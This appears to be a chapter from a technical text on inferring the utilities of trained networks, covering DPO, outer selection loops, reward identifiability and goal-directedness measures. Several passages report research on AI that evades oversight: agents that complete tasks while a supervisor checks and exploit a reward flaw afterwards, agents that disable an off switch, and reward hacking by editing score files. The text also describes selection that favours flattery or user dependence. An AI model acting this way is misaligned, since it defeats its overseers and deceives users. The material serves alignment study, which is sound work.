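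$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the weights so that this formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. After training, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \log 1.2 = 0.018$ and $0.1 \log 0.8 = -0.022$. The difference is 0.041, so the implied chance that a rater prefers the first answer is $\sigma(0.041)$, or 51%.

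A small $\beta$ makes the policy favor an answer much more strongly than the raters do. If 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the odds are 4 to 1, but the policy that fits their preferences has odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, so it writes the second answer about once in a million attempts.

### Cause or redescription

We can calculate an implicit reward for any network that gives every answer some probability, even one with random weights, so having one is no evidence that a network is trying to achieve anything. Readers could mistake the subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", for a claim that the trained network pursues this reward.

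The implicit reward also depends on which reference model we compare with. If the reference probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the same network would have implicit rewards of $-0.015$ and 0.029. The second answer would have the higher reward, although the network still usually writes the first.

Suppose there is a third answer that no rater has seen. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and the trained network gives them 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. The ratio of the first two is still 1.5, so the network predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as before. But the unseen answer now has the highest implicit reward, 0.099 against $-0.171$ for the first, even though this doesn't reflect anyone's preference. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes the related point that the quality of this reward depends on how well the language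 model generates text.

The implicit reward poses the same problem in a causal model as the two utilities that count bicycles. For a given reference model and $\beta$, the policy determines the implicit reward, so we can't change the reward without changing the policy. DPO does use the implicit reward in training, taking larger steps on pairs that it currently ranks wrongly, but the finished network doesn't have to compute it to write an answer. The implicit reward is therefore better understood as a redescription of the policy than as a cause.

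The preference data, on the other hand, are a cause of the policy. If we swap the labels on every pair and retrain, the network comes to favour the answers it used to avoid. But human approval of the network's answers isn't a utility of this training process, because it fails the second check for a terminal arrow, which cuts the answers off from their effects. Even if nobody ever reads what the network writes, retraining on swapped labels still reverses the policy, because DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't have the network write anything during training. If approval were a utility, this response to the labels would disappear, but it persists, as it did for the toy car on the warped board.

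We can find a utility if we treat the implied preference as the decision. DPO trains the network to predict which answer a rater chose, using the log loss of that prediction. If we make the loss independent of the prediction, the gradient is zero and swapping the labels has no effect. DPO on fixed data is therefore another case of prediction from historical data, with a utility that the network's own answers can't influence.

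Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a reward model, and under ideal conditions the two methods have the same best policy. They can still respond differently to a change in the environment. Suppose an answer can contain code that edits the file where the scoring program saves its results. Reinforcement learning scores each answer after the network writes it, so training could reinforce the edit. DPO trains on pairs of answers that raters have already compared, so it would reinforce the edit only if those pairs included such answers and raters preferred them. The network's own answers can influence its DPO training only if engineers collect new comparisons of them and run DPO again.

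### Learners that acquire a longer-run objective

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when engineers add an outer loop of selection around ordinary training. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed to a learner that would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden from a learner that wouldn't. The incentive to predict 0.806 for the restaurant is present in both versions of the website, but hidden from the one that uses ordinary gradients.

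Their main experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. The reward at each step depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |
| Cooperated on the last step | $0.5$ | $0$ |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but always defecting yields $-0.5$ per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues used a policy gradient that credits each action only with the reward from the same step. On its own, this learner almost always came to defect, as its designers would expect.

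They then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, including their weights, and randomly adjusts settings such as the step size. They measured performance by the reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward or set the policy gradient to optimize for future rewards. Shorter intervals and larger populations made this more common.

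Selection on a single step's reward can favour cooperation because a learner that usually cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step. Its reward is therefore usually about 0, while a learner that usually defects gets about $-0.5$. Population-based training compares learners whose earlier actions have put them in different situations, so it copies the cooperators. The policy gradient instead favours defection, which gives the higher reward when the two actions are compared in the same situation.

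Krueger and colleagues proposed this explanation and a simpler one, that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. They ran a control experiment for each. When they replaced population-based training in the outer loop with a second policy gradient that maximised the total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. This result fits the simpler explanation.

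The other control, a Q-learner with no outer loop, estimated only the immediate reward of each action and acted at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. To see how this can happen, suppose the learner spends equal time in periods when it cooperates 95% of the time and periods when it defects 95% of the time. Averaged over both, cooperation earns about $-0.10$ and defection about $-0.41$. Cooperation looks better because it mostly follows earlier cooperation, although defecting would earn more at any given moment.

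In a second experiment, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both gave the lowest expected error on the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first gives about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting values near zero, but large populations often failed.

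As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner. This cuts the path from a learner's action to its own later reward. Cooperation fell to near the level seen without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. This supports the view that the outer loop had favoured cooperation because of its later effects.

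Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, raised accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. A recommender that drives away unpredictable users can improve its accuracy without getting better at predicting anyone. These effects were built into the simulation, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, selection led to larger changes only above 60% accuracy. Rotating the recommenders didn't work well in this simulation.

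### Checkpoints, data filters and deployment

Laboratories also select among networks less formally. Engineers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and later choose one. They usually select far less often than population-based training does, but a single choice can have a large effect on a trait that some candidates already have.

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one that brings back the most users in a month-long trial. Each version has an independent 5% chance of having learned to make users dependent on it, and a version with this trait always beats those without it. The chance that the company releases a chatbot with the trait is then $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, compared with 5% if it chose at random. No gradient rewarded dependence, and the training episodes may have been too short for dependence to affect any reward, but the company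 selected the chatbot based on what happened over a whole month.

Data filters can have a similar effect over several rounds. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. Engineers keep only the answers that users rate highly, which include 80% of the flattering ones and 40% of the others, and train the next version to predict the answers they kept. The odds of flattery start at 1:9 and double each round, so after four rounds 64% of the answers are flattering. Each training run only minimises log loss on a fixed set of text, but the full loop raises the share of answers that pass the filter.

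Mixing in text by people limits this. If half the training data in each round is fresh human text in which 10% of answers are flattering, the share settles at 25%:

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.4(1-p)}$$

Hardt analyses repeated training on mixtures of real and model-generated text, and gives conditions under which the starting model's influence disappears. It disappears in this example, where the share of flattering answers approaches 25% whatever it was at first. The filter still affects the result, since the share would instead settle at 10% if flattering and other answers were equally likely to pass the filter.

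Deciding whether to deploy a model is also a form of selection. Suppose a company keeps a monitor's output out of the reward, but refuses to deploy any model the monitor flags and trains a new one instead. The monitor doesn't affect the gradient, but it still affects which weights people use. If 10% of models misbehave and the monitor flags 80% of those, with no false alarms, about 2.2% of deployed models will misbehave. This is much better than 10%, but the remaining misbehaving models are all ones the monitor missed.

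These calculations assume that the trait already exists in some candidates. Choosing among 20 checkpoints can't produce a complicated strategy that none of them has learned, whereas gradient descent can build one over many thousands of steps. The outer loops matter because they can respond to effects that the gradient leaves out.

### The same reward under different algorithms

The Q-learner that learned to cooperate without any outer loop shows that how an algorithm assigns credit can matter as much as the reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this in situations where the action taken may differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor intervenes.

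In the main experiment, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In 10% of cases, it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. In either setting, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of $-3$.

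Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same policy every time. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | $-2.6$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | $-2.6$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | $0.6$ |
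| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | $2.7$ |

Q-learning assumes that the agent can take the best action at every later step. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, the algorithm lowers its estimate for aborting, because that is the action taken. Its estimate for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3, so the agent keeps choosing reality and the supervisor keeps stopping it.

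Sarsa is related to Q-learning, but it evaluates the next action instead of assuming the best one. The virtual version uses the action the policy would have chosen and gives the same result as Q-learning. The empirical version uses the action that took place, so it learns that reality usually ends in an abort and chooses the simulation. It doesn't learn to change the behaviour that triggers the abort.

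Evolution strategies try slightly different policies and favour those with higher total rewards, without any assumptions about why one policy does better. They found the policy that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

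Two further experiments show that ignoring interventions isn't always desirable. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm either accounts for changes to the agent's actions or ignores them, whether the supervisor or the whisky causes them.

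If we reversed the reward function and retrained, we would expect all four algorithms to change their policies, so the reward is a reasonable utility node for each. But they respond to different causal paths to the reward. Removing the supervisor and retraining would not change Q-learning's policy, while evolution strategies would no longer have an incentive to complete the simulated task. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw influence diagrams of the causal structure that an algorithm optimises, which may differ from that of the environment that produces its data. In the diagram for Q-learning, the policy determines the action directly, as if there were no supervisor. Q-learning also violates Kenton and colleagues' assumption that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention, since it would earn more reward by responding to the supervisor.

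A similar choice can arise when engineers train a language model to use a computer. Suppose a monitor blocks an exploit and aborts the task, which gives a negative reward. If the policy gradient assigns this reward to the command the model wrote, the exploit becomes less likely. If the training code records only the abort, the update makes aborting less likely and every other action more likely, including the exploit. The reward and the monitor are the same in both cases, so whether training discourages the exploit depends on which action the code records.

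### Placing utility nodes loop by loop

A trained network may therefore need several influence diagrams, one for each process that shaped its weights. We can draw them as follows:

1. List every loop that changes the weights or chooses which weights people will use. This includes gradient training, searches over settings, data filters, choices among checkpoints, retraining after deployment, and decisions about what to release.
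2. For each loop, write down the quantity that its updates or choices depend on, as the code or the people involved compute it. This is the candidate utility.
3. Change how that quantity depends on the network's outputs, rerun the loop with the other loops held fixed, and see whether the resulting weights change. Then make the outputs irrelevant to the quantity and check that the response disappears.
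4. For each route by which the outputs could affect the quantity, change the strength of that route and leave everything else as it was. Draw the route only if the loop responds.

For a chatbot, the result might look like this:

| Loop | Utility node | Effects of the chatbot's outputs that the loop responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting existing text | log score on the text | none, since the text already exists |
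| DPO on fixed comparisons | log score on the raters' choices | none, since the raters have already chosen |
| Policy gradient with a frozen reward model | the score, after any processing | anything in the episode that changes the score |
| Filtering answers for the next version | whether an answer passes the filter | anything that helps an answer pass |
| Choosing a version after a month's trial | the share of users who return | anything that happens to users during the month |

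The entries in the last column are hypotheses until someone does the fourth step. For example, the policy gradient might not respond to a monitor's interventions if the code records the wrong action.

Rerunning gradient training on a large model takes a lot of compute, but some of the outer loops can be tested without retraining. Engineers can test a choice among checkpoints by applying a different criterion to the saved checkpoints and seeing whether they would have picked another one. For the chatbot, they could rank the 20 versions by how well they answered users' questions instead of by how many users returned. If a different version ranks first, the original criterion affected which network the company released, and it needs its own utility node.

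## How far behaviour determines the utility function

Algorithm 2 labels the cheese as the mouse's utility, but the label doesn't show how much the mouse values cheese, or even whether it likes cheese. A mouse that hated cheese would also change its policy when someone moved the cheese, so the algorithm would give the cheese the same label. We can tell a mouse that likes cheese from one that hates it by watching which way each runs. Mice are harder to tell apart when they differ only in how much they value different amounts of cheese. Suppose a mouse can find nothing, a slice or a whole wheel. A mouse that values these at 0, 1 and 2 and a mouse that values them at 0, 1 and 10 will both take the larger amount whenever they can choose between two of them.

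Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known from the start that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this in the 2000 paper that formally introduced the field.

### Constant utilities

The most extreme candidate is a constant utility function, which assigns the same value to every outcome. Every policy maximises it, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it yields no false predictions only because it yields no substantive ones.

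The condition for a non-trivial agent, which requires the system's behaviour to differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, solves part of this problem. It excludes the wind-up toy, which goes right in every setting. But the condition does not restrict the utility. The mouse that wants cheese changes its behaviour, and its policy is also a best response for a constant utility, so it still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. We could exclude constant utilities by requiring that no single policy be a best response in every setting. A utility that rewards getting cheese meets this requirement, since going right is best in some settings and going left is best in others.

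### Rewards that look different but lead to the same policy

Even if we exclude constant functions, very different rewards can have the same best policy. Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. It discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step. Its best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there.

Now we give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

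$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. With a potential of 0 for the hall and $-10$ for the kitchen, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | $-8$ |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 10 |

The shaped reward penalises entering the kitchen and rewards leaving it, but staying there is still the better plan. Leaving and coming back earns $10 + 0.9 \times (-8) = 2.8$ over two steps, while staying earns $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. Under the original reward, the same two plans earn 0.9 and 1.9, so staying is better by 1 in both cases. Over a whole episode, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan.

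Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Similarly, in a one-step problem, adding any amount that depends only on the situation to the utility doesn't change which actions are best. The prompt-only term that cancels out in direct preference optimisation is one such amount.

A reward can also change without affecting behaviour when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the vacuum robot succeeds nine times in ten when it drives to a dirty room, and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is 0.9, and would still be 0.9 if it earned $-1$ for success and 18 for failure. If driving to the clean room earns 0, the robot drives to the dirty room under either reward, even though the second punishes success. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts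 and colleagues, 2022) calls this change redistribution. It is possible only if the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward each kind of data would leave undetected, even with an unlimited amount of it from one environment:

| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
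|---|---|
| A policy that takes every optimal action and no others | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| A noisy policy that makes costly mistakes less often | shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and any change to steps that no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | changes to impossible steps only |
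| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | changes to impossible steps, multiplication by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that preserve zero and the order of rewards |

Comparing parts of episodes is very informative because a rater can then judge single steps. A rater with the original reward would prefer the robot to stay in the kitchen, while a rater with the shaped reward would prefer it to leave.

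Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because how often a rater errs depends on how much better one option is. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, with the noise set to a standard level, a rater picks the better option 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. A rater who never made mistakes would pick the better option every time either way. But the inference relies on the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how much better one option is.

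### What we assume about rationality

The same goes for noisy policies. Suppose a mouse runs towards the cheese only 20% of the time. It dislikes cheese if we assume that it usually does what it likes best, but it may well like cheese if we assume that it usually misreads its sense of smell. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't learn both the mouse's reward and its way of making mistakes from its behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. As Skalse and Abate recount, some degenerate combination of reward and decision rule always fits the behaviour equally well.

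Skalse and Abate asked how wrong an assumption about rationality can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If an algorithm assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can make the reward unreliable. Other algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. They still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But the inferred reward ranks all other policies correctly only if the system is Boltzmann-rational, although the algorithm may be wrong about how noisy the system is.

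For example, a mouse might go to the better side 90% of the time whether the other side is worse by a crumb of cheese or by a whole wheel. The Boltzmann formula then gives an advantage of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in both cases. This correctly identifies the better side but wrongly implies that the mouse would give up as much for a crumb as for a wheel.

### Changing the environment

A reward that fits behaviour in one environment may predict badly in another. If the vacuum robot gets a better brush and always succeeds, the reward that assigns $-1$ to success predicts that it will avoid the dirty room. The shaped kitchen reward also predicts badly if the robot becomes more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Staying in the kitchen forever is then worth $2/(1-0.5) = 4$ and leaving is worth 10, so the shaped reward predicts that the robot will leave, while the original reward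 predicts that it will stay.

Even a small change can have this effect. If we make the kitchen's potential $-1000$, a robot that maximises the shaped reward will leave at a discount factor just below 0.899. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the discount factor in an environment where actions matter, two rewards that fit the earlier behaviour can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same holds after any change to the effects of actions, if the reward can depend on the outcome.

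This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, but it also means that changing the environment can be very informative. If we fit the better brush, retrain the robot and find that it still drives to the dirt, we can rule out the reward that punishes success. Each mechanism intervention tests every candidate utility in the same way, and we keep only those for which the policy is a best response in every setting.

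We can use this to measure how much the mouse values a slice. Let nothing be worth 0, a wheel 1 and a slice $v$. The mouse gets a slice if it goes left. If it goes right, it gets a wheel with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing. A mouse that maximises expected utility goes right when $q > v$. If it goes right at $q = 0.7$, then learns that $q$ has changed to 0.4 and goes left, $v$ lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Testing the midpoint each time halves the range, so ten more experiments narrow it to about 0.0003. The mouse with values of 0, 1 and 2 has $v = 0.5$, and the one with 0, 1 and 10 has $v = 0.1$. A single experiment at $q = 0.3$ would tell them apart.

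These experiments can't determine the utility function's unit or zero point. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences between gambles determine everything else about it. For a trained network there is also a practical limit. Gradient training responds weakly when two actions are almost equally good, so as $q$ approaches $v$, the experimenter may have to train for a long time before the policy settles.

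Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

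### Measuring how well a utility predicts behaviour

The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't require the policy to be optimal. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

For each level of expected utility that is achievable, they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach it. These policies form a set $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$. The score is the advantage that the best predictor in this set has over random guessing:

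$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal U}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of $+1$ for getting it and $-1$ for missing it. For a single decision, every policy in $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$ has the Boltzmann form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal U]}$ and $\beta$ describes competence. The policy with $\beta = \log 2$ predicts the mouse best, because it goes towards the cheese with probability $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. Its average log probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, which is 0.19 higher than the $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing.

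If the mouse always finds the cheese, the best prediction gives that outcome a log probability of 0, so the score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, or one bit. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, because the measure allows a negative $\beta$. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ gives the same policy. A constant utility always scores zero, because its most random policy is guessing. MEG therefore excludes the constant utilities that satisfy the condition for a non-trivial agent.

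For a sequence of decisions, an algorithm can find $\beta$ iteratively. It computes the most random policy for the current $\beta$, runs that policy and the real one in the environment, and compares how much utility they get. It raises $\beta$ if the real policy gets more and lowers it if the real policy gets less. When the utility is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with $\beta$ to predict the real policy as well as possible. This search can get stuck on a mediocre utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

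MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the edge leading to it. A wind sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. As they replaced more of the agent's optimal moves with random ones, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and the best utility the algorithm could find.

A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. But the score for the best utility found stayed high. The optimal policies took the agent to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. A search for the highest-scoring utility can therefore return a narrower goal than the one that produced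 the policy.

The measure may also give a higher score to a means than to an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, when any utility function of each set of variables is allowed, a policy scores at least as high for a set of intermediate variables as for the target if those variables block every path in the graph between the policy's decisions and the target, including paths through common causes. The theorem doesn't apply to a mouse that follows the cheese. The mouse affects whether it gets cheese only through its position, but the cheese's location influences both its choice and its success. If the cheese is equally often on either side, this mouse scores one bit for getting cheese and zero for its position. The theorem does apply to the vacuum robot if its reward depends only on the sensor reading, so the robot scores at least as high for the reading as for the reward. Separating the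 two takes an experiment like the first check for a terminal arrow, which cuts the reading off from the reward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from those that merely fit the observed conditions.

### Tests on language models

A system can also get a low score because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from willingness by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

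$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested how accurately the model could measure by separately asking it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors as large as those in the estimation task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the real ones 16 cm, the model scores 0.5, because its improvement over random is half the simulated improvement.

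They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its measuring ability allowed.

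Everitt and colleagues measure only whether a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that scores 0.5 for tall towers might therefore be optimal for a utility function that rewards tall towers but subtracts a small penalty for each reading. One could test this explanation by making the towers more valuable or the readings shorter and seeing whether the model measures more.

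Arghal and colleagues found behaviour that the stated goal doesn't explain. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid barely changed the quality of its moves, which fits a model that pursues the goal and doesn't just prefer certain directions. But when they put a key in a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. These runs are compatible with the model valuing keys, but also with a habit of collecting them because keys in games usually open something. If the model stopped going for the key once the prompt made clear that the key had no use, that would favour the habit explanation.

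### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits a formal model that the observer chose. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, which we can check against the definition of MEG.

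In one variation of the mouse example, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would be directed towards anything outside its influence. But when no action affects the utility, the best prediction is a random guess, so the score is zero. A stone also scores zero, because it has only one option. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may already handle the stone, but they object that a score of zero doesn't show that a mouse has no goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that the score measures evidence of a goal. Putting cheese in the grid would let us test whether the mouse pursues it.

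In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is still zero, whether or not the modeller draws an arrow from the mouse's choice to the utility, because both choices have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore wrong to think that the result depends on this arrow.

It is harder to tell how specific an agent's goal is. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or just food. All three goals score one bit, so the score can't distinguish them. Swapping the cheese for another piece, or for bread, could separate them, but there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested. The observer has to decide which distinctions matter, just as someone has to choose the variables before Algorithm 2 can label them.

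Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that when two mice each have to take the other's choice into account, the graph becomes cyclic and the calculation intractable. But if the mice move at the same time, neither can respond to the other's actual move. Only their policies depend on each other, and mechanised models allow such loops. We can also score one mouse while holding the other's policy fixed. Working out what behaviour a large group of agents will settle into can still take far too much computation, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion.

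The score depends on which variables, actions and candidate utilities the observer chooses, but it isn't arbitrary. Two observers who make the same choices will get the same score for the same policy. If they choose different candidate utilities, they can look for an intervention under which those candidates predict different behaviour.

### What a known utility reveals

If we already know the utility, behaviour under many interventions can reveal what an agent has learned about the world. The theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in *Robust agents learn causal world models* makes this precise for agents that know which intervention is in force and choose a policy for it. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's own policy.

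Each intervention is local, meaning it replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, for instance by fixing or flipping it. The experimenter can also mix interventions at random. If an agent has zero regret under all such mixtures, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows and whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

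The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a feeder puts cheese on the right with probability $r$ when a lamp is on, and always on the left when it is off. The mouse can see neither the lamp nor the cheese, but it knows that we will switch the lamp on with probability $\alpha$. The cheese is then on the right with probability $\alpha r$, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right when $\alpha r > 0.5$. If it switches from left to right at $\alpha = 0.625$, we can infer how the lamp affects the cheese from the mouse's behaviour, since $r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

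The theorem has exceptions for finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. It also requires that the best policy depend on the environment, and that the agent's decision not affect the variables the utility depends on. The mouse with the lamp meets the last condition because running left or right doesn't move the cheese, but most reinforcement learning problems don't meet it. Levine describes a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel for agents that can pursue many goals that take several steps. From such an agent's policy, one can extract the probabilities with which its actions change the environment. When the goals chain together $n$ subgoals, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

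Richens and Everitt take the utility as known, and the calculation with the lamp depends on that assumption. If the mouse values cheese on the right twice as much as cheese on the left, it should go right when $2\alpha r > 1 - \alpha r$, or $\alpha r > 1/3$. The same switch at $\alpha = 0.625$ then implies $r = 0.53$. Levine stresses that behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model of the world without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

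An experimenter could tell these two combinations apart by bypassing the lamp and placing the cheese on the right with a known probability. A mouse that values both sides equally would switch sides when this probability passes one half, and one that values the right twice as much would switch at one third. This works only if the mouse has correctly learned the new probability, or believes what the experimenter tells it.

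## Finding out what a trained network pursues

Reward can only distinguish networks by what they do in training, so it can't separate a robot that heads for dirt from one that heads for light if dirt and light always appear together. To find out which robot they have, researchers must change the conditions and watch what the trained network does. They have tried this with small game-playing networks and, more recently, with large language models.

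### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places and ran the networks without further training. The networks still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

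A network that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so the results need a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained network got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained network did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead used an agent that could not see the coin as their baseline, and their network missed the coin somewhat less often than that agent did. Their network may therefore have had a weak tendency to seek the coin.

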